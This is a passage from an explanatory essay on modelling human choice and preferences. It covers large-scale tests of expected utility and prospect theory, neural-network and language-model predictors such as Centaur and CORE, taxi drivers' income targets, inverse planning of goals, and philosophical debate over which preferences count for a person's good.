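| To eat next week | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

She orders fruit for next week, but when next week comes she takes the chocolate. The four utilities in this example stay the same while the weight she gives them changes, and to predict those weights we need to know β and how long she has to wait for the snack.

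## Which model predicts choices better

Read and van Leeuwen's study of snack orders tested a single prediction. Researchers can also fit several models to thousands or millions of choices and compare how well they predict choices not used in the fitting. Comparisons on one-off gambles include expected utility theory, while those on repeated choices are mostly between learning models with different kinds of memory.

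### One-off gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many problems as the largest earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one of their choices, picked at random.

Researchers testing expected utility usually assume a particular shape for the utility curve, so a bad result may only mean that they assumed the wrong one. Peterson and colleagues avoided this problem by using a neural network to find the best-fitting curve. They did the same for the probability weights in prospect theory, then tried models with fewer and fewer constraints. They fitted each model to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. A model got a problem right if it favoured the gamble that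 most people chose, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Model | What it allows | Problems right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility curve, with the true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility curve and any weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves and two weightings, mixed differently for each problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything, including effects of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.81% |

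Expected utility does well on the problems Peterson and colleagues tested. Its accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points below the best model's, and prospect theory improves on it by less than one point. These problems cover a much wider range than the ones Kahneman and Tversky chose to expose expected utility's failures.

The percentages understate the difference, though, because a model gets full credit for predicting that 51 percent of people will choose a gamble that 95 percent choose. Peterson and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the squared error of the predicted percentages. By that measure, the largest improvement came from letting each gamble affect the value of the other, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. For instance, £10 might seem like a lot beside a gamble that pays at most £12 but little beside one that could pay £100.

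The mixture of theories predicts choices nearly as well as the unconstrained network and is much easier to interpret. One of its utility curves treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. The mix depends mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes on offer and how much the outcomes vary. This counts against the idea that people have one stable utility curve for money. Someone defending that idea could include the rejected gamble in the description of each outcome, but would then also need the mixing rule to predict choices.

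With less data, theories do better than networks. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which researchers used data from 210 choice problems to predict choices in 60 new ones. Each model's score was the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict another person's choice equally well. The winner, which combined machine learning with the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST, scored 23.7. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, and the only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th out of 20 with 15.2.

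BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes it as a partly biased process of mental sampling, combined with sensitivity to average payoffs. In this model, a person imagines some ways the gambles might turn out and leans towards the gamble that does better. When Plonsky and colleagues looked only at choices made before people saw any results, BEAST scored 15.2 and the better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2. However, BEAST had more data to learn from, because its creators also fitted it to choices made after feedback. In Peterson and colleagues' much larger dataset, it did worse than the unconstrained network.

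Plonsky and colleagues also note that feedback strongly affects people's choices even when it contains no new information. Suppose a woman is told that a gamble pays £10 half the time. If she believes this, losing three times in a row gives her no information about the fourth. An expected-utility maximiser with fixed tastes would have no reason to change her choice, yet people often change theirs. They may have come to distrust the stated odds, which would be a change in their beliefs but not necessarily in their tastes. Either way, a model whose only input is the gambles on offer will miss the effect.

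### Choosing repeatedly among four options

Eckstein and colleagues studied choices that depend on experience. In their online game, players chose one of four pictures on each trial and won 1 to 100 points. Each picture's average payoff drifted over the 150 trials of a round, so players had to keep checking whether the other pictures had improved. The final dataset contained 617,871 choices by 862 people.

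The best standard learning model that Eckstein and colleagues found had six adjustable parameters. In addition to the usual updating of estimated values, it lets all the values drift back towards their starting level and allows for a player's tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of this model with neural networks, one step at a time, and tested each version on people whose data they had held out.

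| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best standard learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with networks in place of its equations | 60.8% |
| Networks that also take the other pictures' values into account | 65.4% |
| Networks with a separate memory | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network | 68.3% |

Replacing the equations hardly helped, and the difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The networks could learn any rule for computing a new value from an old value and a new reward, and they learned nearly the same rule as the standard model. So the model needed more information rather than different equations.

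Some of that information concerned the other pictures, and the rest came from the past. The other pictures matter because 50 points is a good result if they usually give 10, but a poor one if one of them usually gives 90. Once the model had a separate memory, it predicted as well as the general recurrent network, which has almost no built-in structure. Removing any of the model's remaining constraints did not improve its predictions further.

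### What the memory held

In the standard model, the values both summarise past rewards and determine the next choice. The model with a separate memory has extra variables that affect the choice only indirectly, by determining how much value a given reward adds. Sixty points can therefore make a picture very attractive at one moment and only slightly attractive at another.

Eckstein and colleagues fed the fitted model sequences of rewards to find out what its memory tracked. Some variables tracked only the last few rewards, while others tracked the whole history and so reflected how rewarding the game had been overall. An extreme run of rewards could affect the memory for several dozen trials. The memory also changed during a round, so that the same reward produced a lower value early than late. This would lead players to explore more at the start of a round than later on.

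The variable that explained the most variation controlled how sensitive a player was to the size of a reward. When it was high, players tended to stay with a picture that had just given a large reward and leave one that had just given a small one. The variable rose slightly after large rewards and fell slightly after small ones, so players who had been doing well were choosier. It also predicted how quickly players responded, although Eckstein and colleagues had not fitted the model to response times.

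Memory also explains why, for a given latest reward, players were more likely to stay with a picture whose payoff had just risen. The standard model, simple reward learning, predicts the opposite. Suppose one picture pays 80 points and then 60, while another pays 40 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the model values the first picture at 62.5 and the second at 52.5, so it favours the first. The players' preference fits Gershman's idea that people like things to improve, but it also fits an expected-utility maximiser who expects a rising payoff to keep rising.

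Players often chose the same picture many times in a row, then tried each of the four once. Eckstein and colleagues let each fitted model play the game by itself and compared its choices with people's.

| | People | Flexible learning model | With other pictures' values | With separate memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run on one picture | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of sweeps through all four | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

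A player who sweeps may have decided to check every picture, and perhaps she holds that goal until she finishes, but a habit of moving from key to key would produce the same sequence. Researchers could distinguish the two by disabling a key halfway through a sweep and offering another way to see that picture. A player with the goal of checking all four should use the alternative, while a player with a habit would probably just press the next key.

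The experiment was not designed to detect changing goals. Everyone's task throughout was to win points. Players tried to win them even though they received £12 an hour regardless of their score. The results show that people retain more information about the past than the standard model allows, but they don't show that this information includes goals.

Some of the network's advantage may also come from differences between people. A flexible model can infer a person's playing style from her first few choices and so predict the rest of the round better, even if that style never changes. Eckstein and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation but could not rule out that it contributes.

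### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues used much smaller networks, with as few as one unit, so they could see what each network did. They compared the networks with more than 30 standard models on three tasks with monkeys, rats and mice. A network with two units predicted the monkeys' choices best, and one with four units was best for mice in a harder task. In each task, each network beat every standard model that carried the same number of variables from trial to trial.

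The standard models included ideal observers, which are given the rules of the task and update their estimates exactly as probability theory requires. They are the study's closest equivalent to expected-utility maximisers, at least if each reward is worth the same to the animal. The tiny networks predicted the animals' choices better than the ideal observers did. Ji-An and colleagues take this as evidence that the animals were not choosing optimally, but it doesn't show that their goals changed, because they could have wanted the same reward throughout and learned about it imperfectly.

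Predicting people's choices required larger networks. Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than ten standard models on data from three human tasks, each with between 918 and 1,961 participants. The best networks had 5 to 20 units, though networks with 2 to 4 units still beat standard models of the same size.

These human participants had completed only 150 to 200 trials each, far fewer than the 500 to 3,000 that the networks needed to outperform simpler models of individual animals. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all the participants, then trained a small network for each participant to reproduce the large one's probabilities for that person. These probabilities contain more information than the choices themselves. A probability of 0.8, for example, shows that an option was likely but not certain, which a single choice can't show. For one representative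 mouse, this method cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. But a model based partly on other people's data may miss what is unusual about the person it is supposed to describe.

A network with one or two units can still represent something like a goal. The student who alternated between writing and resting, for example, needed only one variable to record which goal she had. We can learn from a network's size how much of the past it needs for its predictions, but not what that information is about.

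### One model for many experiments

All these networks learned one task at a time. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model for many tasks. Centaur was made by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. It predicts a choice by giving a probability for each option, based on the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

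On held-out participants, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised models from the research literature, such as prospect theory for gambles and several kinds of reinforcement learning for other tasks. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, and the specialised models gave about 0.57. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model. Llama without Centaur's extra training scored 0.58, so general knowledge from text was not enough to outperform the specialised models.

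Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The collection included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, but not a version about magic carpets. On the magic carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model scored 0.61, where lower scores mean better predictions. The collection also had no slot machine games with exactly three options. On a game of this kind, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model scored 0.98. When Centaur played a two-option task by itself, continuing from its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

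Two of Centaur's creators have since built a much smaller model that usually predicts better. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, call it CORE. It has 452,608 parameters, while Centaur has about 70 billion, and its basic operation is to update a memory:

new memory = forgetting × old memory + learning rate × (input − what the memory predicted)

CORE stores each new item under a "key", which lets it retrieve the item later when something similar comes up. How quickly it forgets and learns depends on the current input. It stacks six layers of these memories. CORE is therefore a hidden-state model that is recursive in time.

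Binz and Schulz took their data from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced the collection, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They used 137 experiments in which people answered by pressing buttons, and kept 597,873 choices for testing. Dividing each model's total negative log-likelihood by that number gives an average of 0.44 for CORE and 0.65 for Centaur. CORE predicted better in 47 of the 62 studies. The comparison isn't quite fair to Centaur, because CORE had trained on other participants from the same experiments, whereas Centaur had trained on Psych-101.

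Binz and Schulz then ran CORE on simulated experiments and checked whether its choices showed effects that the original studies had reported in people.

| Type of experiment | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 |
| Risk and delay | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 |

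CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects, but only 42 with forgetting removed and 22 with a single layer. So its success depends on how its memory works, not just on having a memory. A Transformer of similar size, which can look back over the whole session, predicted choices worse than CORE in every study.

When one game ended and another began, parts of CORE's memory faded much faster. In the most affected variable, information lasted 80 percent less time. People may similarly clear their minds when they start something new. CORE has no separate variable for goals and no mechanism for planning, so the faster fading doesn't establish that a goal was dropped. A typical session lasts less than an hour, so these data can't show how CORE would model an ambition that lasts for years.

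Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, provide further evidence that recurrent networks can predict human choices in many tasks. They trained a separate network on human choices in each of 25 tasks. In the 23 tasks with distinct options, the networks beat random guessing by an average of 37.6 percentage points on held-out people. Random guessing is easy to beat, so this result doesn't show how much better the networks were than a standard learning model.

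### Does better prediction reveal the mechanism?

Critics of Centaur mostly accept that it predicts well but object to calling it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanisms of thought, and so leads towards a unified model of behaviour rather than of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring that a system resembles a person just because their outputs are similar, and adds that artificial neural networks resemble brains only superficially.

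These objections matter less to someone who, like Friedman, only wants predictions, but even he needed to know where a formula works. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, say that nobody has tested whether models trained on Psych-101 still work in conditions that produce more extreme results than any in the collection. A model that has learned the right mechanism is more likely to work in those conditions than one that exploits regularities in the data.

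Cao and colleagues point out another weakness of the usual test. After every choice, researchers return the model to the participant's real history, so its mistakes never affect its later predictions. A model that gives a slightly wrong probability each time can score well, yet reach a situation no person would reach when it plays the whole game. This is why simulations like those by Eckstein and colleagues, and by Binz and Schulz, are a valuable addition to prediction scores.

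A model trained only on people's past choices can predict their next choice almost as well as one also trained on what motivated those choices. In one condition of Xie's experiment, the artificial choosers responded only to rewards, apart from some random choices. The language model had a negative log-likelihood of 0.392 after training on choices and rewards and 0.475 after training on choices alone, compared with 1.386 for guessing among the four options. Without the reward data, the typical probability it gave to the actual choice fell only from 0.68 to 0.62.

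This is possible because a chooser's past choices reflect the rewards she received. If she has picked the same option eight times, it has probably been giving good rewards, so a model can predict a ninth choice without seeing any rewards. The same shortcut may work in data from real people. Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised this concern about Centaur in 2025.

If the fully trained models used rewards as the choosers did, their predictions should have become much worse when Xie replaced a chooser's rewards with another chooser's.

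| What made the predictions | Rise in negative log-likelihood after replacing the rewards |
|---|---|
| The choosers' true rule | 2.07 |
| Recurrent network | 0.46 |
| Language model | 0.19 |
| Transformer | 0.08 |

Rewards were all that mattered to the choosers, but a researcher who had only the Transformer might conclude that rewards hardly mattered. In Xie's grid task, the language model responded much more strongly, but its predictions still worsened by only 0.72, compared with 1.50 for the true rule.

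The same caution applies to goals. A recurrent network could correctly predict that the student will keep writing from the fact that she has been writing for the past hour, without representing her goal. The difference between a network that represents the goal and one that doesn't would appear only when her laptop broke. If a network had been trained only on uninterrupted sessions, nothing in its training would lead it to predict that she'd continue on paper.

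### Taxi drivers' targets

Some goals are amounts of money, so researchers can look for them directly in people's work outside the laboratory. In 1997 the economists Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler studied taxi drivers in New York. The drivers could decide when to end a shift, and their hourly earnings varied from day to day. A driver who wants the most money for her time should work longer on busy days than on quiet ones.

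In two of their three samples, Camerer and colleagues found that drivers worked fewer hours when their hourly earnings were higher. Among inexperienced drivers, a 10 percent rise in hourly earnings went with roughly 10 percent fewer hours. We would expect this if drivers stopped once they had earned a fixed amount for the day.

Suppose a driver's daily target is $200. She works 10 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $25, so she earns $400 in 18 hours. If she split the same 18 hours evenly between the two days, she would earn $405. If she worked 6 hours on the lower-paying day and 12 on the higher-paying one, she would earn $420.

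Mistakes in the records can produce the same pattern even if drivers have no targets. If a driver earns $200 in 10 hours but the record shows only 8, her hourly earnings will look like $25 instead of $20, and the day will seem both shorter and better paid than it was. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but their samples were small.

In 2015 Henry Farber repeated the analysis with records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not the higher earnings were predictable. Only about an eighth of the variation in their hourly earnings was unexpected, so a target based on drivers' expectations could have had only a limited effect. Drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to leave the job, and those who stayed soon got better at working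 when earnings were high. This is some evidence for the argument that losses push people towards consistent choices. Farber's findings also weaken Juechems and Summerfield's use of taxi drivers as an example of a learned set point.

Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reopened the question in 2021 by looking at when during a shift drivers earned their money. Drivers who had earned more were more likely to stop, but recent earnings had a much stronger effect than earlier ones. Thakral and Tô explained this with a target that adjusts during the shift, after a delay.

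Two hypothetical drivers each expect to make $200 in eight hours, and each gets an unexpected $40. Their income targets then rise every hour by half the remaining gap. The first driver got the extra money five hours ago, so her target has risen by $38.75 and she is only $1.25 ahead of it. The second has just got the money and is $40 ahead, so she is more likely to go home. Both have $240 after eight hours, so an economist who assumed that only total income and hours worked mattered would predict the same decision from both.

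An adjusting target can explain why studies of whole days find little sign of targets. By the end of a shift, the target has already adjusted to most of the day's early surprises. Recent earnings might also matter because a driver who has just made a lot of money has often had a busy hour and may be tired. Separating the two explanations requires comparing hours that were equally busy but paid differently.

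If Thakral and Tô are right, a driver's target is a hidden variable that depends on its previous value and on new experience, and it is much closer to a goal than anything in the memory of Eckstein and colleagues' model. But Thakral and Tô inferred the target from when drivers stopped working, without asking them what they were aiming for. The target may be only an expectation, and the driver may be disappointed when she falls short of it. Their model is also a version of utility theory with a moving reference point, so its success would not show that drivers lack a utility function.

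### Expected utility against changing goals

None of these studies uses the same set of choices to compare an expected-utility maximiser with fixed tastes and a model whose hidden state includes changing goals. Peterson and colleagues tested expected utility, but their models treated each pair of gambles separately and didn't use memory. Eckstein and colleagues compared models with memory mainly against learning models, which also lacked changing goals. Centaur was compared with prospect theory on gambles and with learning models on other tasks.

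One reason is that expected utility theory does not by itself predict repeated choices. In the game with four pictures, a researcher would first have to specify how a player thinks the payoffs drift and how far ahead she plans. Trying an unfamiliar picture can be worthwhile even if it will probably pay less, because the player may learn something that helps her later. Working out the best plan for 150 trials is very difficult, so a player with fixed tastes might fail to follow it because she has limited time to think.

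Holton and colleagues' fishing game comes closer to the right test because it compared players with a model that planned ahead. But the experiment was small, and it did not fully test expected utility, because an expected utility model could also include a dislike of giving up.

A fairer test would give both models the same beliefs, memory of past events and limits on planning. Only one would have a variable for the current goal, which could change what the person values. Researchers would assign each player one of two goals, then put them all in the same situation with the same rewards. They would fit both models to some of the players and use both to predict what the others do when an obstacle or a better option appears. If the model with the goal variable predicted no better, there would be little reason to include the variable.

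## Inferring what people want and what is good for them

Helping a person is harder than predicting her choices. For prediction, we can use whichever model predicts best. But a doctor or a pension adviser needs to know what the person was trying to get, and two models that predict the same choice can attribute different goals to her.

### Reading preferences from choices

Economists often infer a person's preferences from what she buys, without asking what goes on in her head. Paul Samuelson developed this approach, called revealed preference, in the 1930s and 1940s. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets and bought the first, she prefers the first.

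The theory that a shopper chooses by a single ranking has the merit that her purchases can contradict it. Suppose a basket of cheese costs £10 and a basket of fish £9, and she buys the cheese. A week later the prices have swapped, and she buys the fish. Each time she turned down the cheaper basket, so no single ranking fits both choices. But if we allow her tastes to change from week to week, we can explain these purchases and any others. So we can infer a preference from her choices only if we assume that it stayed the same between them.

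The approach also assumes that people are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as a useful approximation in many cases. They add that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail. For example, throwing away a winning position in chess doesn't show that the player wanted to lose.

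### From a path to a goal

A woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and set off for her next destination. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use this example to introduce a method for inferring goals from actions. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, and inverse planning goes from the actions back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

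P(goal if actions) ∝ P(actions if goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide by the total over all the possible goals to get probabilities.

Suppose the woman is going either to a café in the east or to a station in the west, and each is equally likely at first. People are a little erratic, so each step takes her towards her goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. After one step east, the probability that she is going to the café is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

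She takes three steps east and then three steps west. The table compares an observer who assumes her goal is fixed with one who assumes she has a 10 percent chance of switching to the other goal after each step.

| What she has done | Probability of café, fixed goal | Probability of café, goal can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step east | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 steps east | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Then 1 step west | 0.94 | 0.61 |
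| Then 2 steps west | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Then 3 steps west | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The first observer has to treat either the steps east or the steps west as noise, and ends up with no idea where she is going. The second gives less weight to old evidence, so he thinks she is now probably heading for the station. But this also limits how confident he can be. However far east she had walked, he would never have been more than about 96 percent sure she was going to the café.

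Baker and colleagues tested which assumption people make. In each of two experiments, 16 people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. One group gave their ratings as the dot moved, while the other saw the whole path before judging what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions of four models.

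| Assumption about the goal | Ratings as the dot moved | Ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| It is fixed | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It is fixed, but there may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The fixed-goal model did worst because it could account for a detour only as erratic movement by the dot. The last model did nearly as well as the changing-goal model, but failed when the latest move was ambiguous. In some mazes, the dot went around a wall when it could have taken a gap that led more directly to goal B. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest move fitted both equally well, because they remembered the route it had taken.

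These experiments measured only what observers believe, since the dots had no goals. They show that people readily explain behaviour by a change of goal, but not that goals change. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task itself may also have made the group looking back more willing to give such explanations.

### Separating wants from competence

Inverse planning works only if the observer knows roughly how well people pursue their goals. The inference about the woman in the street assumed that she steps towards her goal 80 percent of the time. If she stepped away from it 80 percent of the time, the same path would be evidence for the opposite goal.

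Armstrong and Mindermann, who study how an AI system could learn what people want, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores her possible actions, and a "planner", which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. We see only the behaviour, for example that she always picks salad over cake.

| Score for salad | Score for cake | How she chooses | What she picks |
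|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Salad |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Salad |
| 0 | 0 | Takes salad whatever the scores | Salad |

Any reward function can fit a person's behavior if we choose a matching planner, the model of how she turns rewards into actions. This has been proved even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

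Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer, such as the planner that ignores the scores, or a trivial function that gives 1 to whatever she does. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that needs only two extra minus signs. One reverses what she wants and the other reverses how she pursues it, so if she was good at getting what she wants, she is now terrible at it.

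Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it must include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to explain this difference. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, even in the Allais choices. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The proofs about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest of all, its mirror image would be almost as short, so that problem would remain.

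So an observer must make assumptions that can't be drawn from behaviour, about what people are likely to want and what counts as pursuing it reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want. A few seem to appear early in life. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which babies aged six to twelve months expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal, even after the obstacles had changed.

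### A broken diet

On Monday a woman decides to give up cake for a month, but on Thursday she eats a slice. She may have made a mistake, such as thinking the cake had few calories. Her goal may have changed, so that she no longer cares about the diet. Or she may still have had the goal but been more strongly motivated by hunger.

The three readings call for different help. If she made a mistake, a friend should tell her what is in the cake. If her goal has changed, he should leave her alone. If hunger overrode her goal, he might offer her dinner earlier. The readings also make different predictions about what she would do if he tried these things.

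| What the friend does | She made a mistake | Her goal changed | Hunger won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her how many calories the cake has | She leaves it | She eats it | She probably eats it |
| Gives her a filling salad first | She probably eats it | She eats it | She leaves it |
| Offers the next morning to take the rest away | She accepts | She refuses | She accepts |

He could also ask her. Her answer on Thursday morning, before the cake appears, is probably better evidence than her explanation on Friday, when she may want to excuse herself. People also misjudge what moved them, as most of the handgrip participants did when they said which factor had made them tired. An answer is also behaviour, so someone who took Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image seriously could say that she wants the opposite of what she says she wants. We rule this out by assuming that people's statements usually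 reflect their wishes, which seems safe.

Her bodily state is useful evidence because the friend can measure it separately from her choice. If she last ate at noon, hunger is a more likely explanation. But she could have been hungry and also have stopped caring about the diet, so the salad is a better test than the time of her last meal.

Brain scans might show whether she responded strongly to seeing the cake and whether she was still paying attention to her goal. They might even help show that she wanted the cake without expecting to enjoy it. But researchers would first have to know which brain activity goes with a craving and which with a goal, and they learn this mostly by comparing scans with what people do and report. Scans can therefore add detail to the usual assumptions about wants but can't replace them.

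With a fixed-goal model, we have to count the cake as noise or as evidence that she never cared about the diet. If we add hidden states for her hunger and her goal, we can consider all three readings and design tests like the friend's. But if goals can change at any moment, a change of goal will explain every lapse, and we could never conclude that she had failed at anything. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because, as they note, their setting covers behaviour that depends on the past if the whole history goes into the description of the situation. A hidden-state model helps only if it limits how goals change, for instance by making changes rare or tying them to observable events.

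### Reward as evidence about values

The dieter herself may be unsure what she wants. People often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they spent years pursuing what others expected of them. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks seriously and propose that people have beliefs about their own values, and that the brain treats reward as evidence about those values.

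One example is a man's first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. He enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he learns that they are healthy, his estimate rises because he already values health, although he feels no new pleasure. Finally, he reflects that putting any insect in his mouth disgusts him, so his disgust may be weak evidence about whether he wants to eat these.

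Bayes' rule shows how the last step works. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.5 that he really doesn't want to eat escamoles. He expects to feel disgust with probability 0.9 if he really doesn't want them and 0.2 if he does. Feeling disgust therefore raises the probability that he doesn't want them from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. Then he remembers his reflex about insects, which would cause disgust 90 percent of the time by itself. With the reflex included, he would feel disgust with probability 0.99 if he really doesn't want them and 0.92 if he does, so the probability that he doesn't want them falls to 0.52.

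If the brain works like this, people do not ultimately want reward. Someone offered a device that stimulated her reward signals directly would have no reason to use it, because it would only give her false evidence. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends a similar view and compares reward to vision. The brain uses signals from the eye to estimate an object's distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the signals. He gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, without having tasted anything.

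When someone estimates a distance, there is a real distance to get right, but it is less clear that there are real values to get right. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that values exist in the way a fictional character does. Readers can learn about Harry Potter and be wrong about him, although he exists only in books and films. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values would account for most of the rewards she receives. If a woman's rewards change permanently when she has a child, her values have changed. If she thought she wanted power but finds that she hates trampling on people to get it, and would always have hated it, only her beliefs about her values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's rewards might have no such pattern.

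The theory treats a drug rush as interference, like a fault on a television screen. A commenter objected that some people simply say they love the drug. He argued that whether someone disowns the rush depends on how she feels about the idea of herself pursuing the drug. The most serious problem for the theory is that two people could have the same rush, and one could call it a fault while the other called it a discovery about what she values. The reply in the comments was that the drug and the thought of oneself pursuing it may bring different rewards, so a person can value the two differently. That describes her conflict well, but a friend who wanted to give her what she values would still not know whether to help her get the drug or avoid it.

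Another commenter brought up the rats that hated salt until they were short of sodium. He thought it more helpful to say that the rats had always valued a stable body than to say that their values had changed. The reply was to pick whichever description accounts for the rewards more compactly. Wentworth and Lorell use reward signals as well as behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't directly apply to them. But they too rely on simplicity, and they still need a way to decide which rewards to leave out.

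Unlike them, De Font-Reaulx holds that the brain is estimating something that never changes, which he calls "basic value". He also shows that if basic value depends on healthy eating but a person's reward signal responds to sugar, simple learning from the signal will never lead her to the right estimate. On this view, the dieter's resolution could be closer to her real values than her pleasure in the cake.

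In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth proposes that the "yumminess" people feel when they imagine something measures how much they value it. A commenter, paul dfr, replied that he feels very little when he thinks about having a room to sleep in, though it is one of the things he cares about most. He might also feel bad at the thought of giving up a treat to keep a commitment he values. Both examples are convincing and suggest that the feeling measures something closer to excitement than to value.

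### Which preferences count

Even if we knew exactly what a person wanted, we might not know whether getting it would be good for her. A popular view is that people's lives go well when their preferences are satisfied. But if their preferences change, this view has no definite meaning until someone specifies which preferences count.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives two cases that support opposite conclusions about whether to act on present or future wants. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. Fernando can make a binding promise that a tenth of his pension will go to charity. He wants this now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money.

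Both should sign if only present preferences count, and neither should if only later ones do. Yet most people would probably tell Erik to keep his £50, and many would admire Fernando for signing. This is perhaps because Erik is buying something for himself, while Fernando is deciding what to do for others, so Fernando's case may not be about what is good for him.

Later preferences can also be an unstable guide to what someone should choose, because they can depend on the choice itself. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has an idea for a novel that would meet her present standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

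Many philosophers answer that only informed preferences count, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This account works well for simple mistakes. The dieter who misjudged the calories would not have wanted the cake if she had known how many it contained, so a friend who took it away would be acting on her informed preference.

Deferring to a better-informed version of a person works much less well when she can't get the information without becoming a different sort of person. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* made this problem famous. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what it would be like for her, and that having one may change what she cares about most. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade deciding whether to adopt. He currently values time with his friends more than he would value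 time with a child, but he has watched friends become parents and reverse that order. A version of him who had raised a child would be better informed but would also have a parent's values, and it isn't clear why Pettigrew should defer to that version when making the decision.

Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and giving it a utility. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. One reply is that a person can be uncertain about her future utilities just as she can about the weather. If parenthood has a 60 percent chance of being worth 12 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth 3, its expected utility is 8.4, and she can estimate the chances by asking parents who resemble her. Paul answers that someone who decides by statistics about other people is no longer choosing from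 her own point of view. That seems too strict, since patients choose operations this way. A better reason to doubt this method is that parents who say they are glad are judging by values they acquired by becoming parents.

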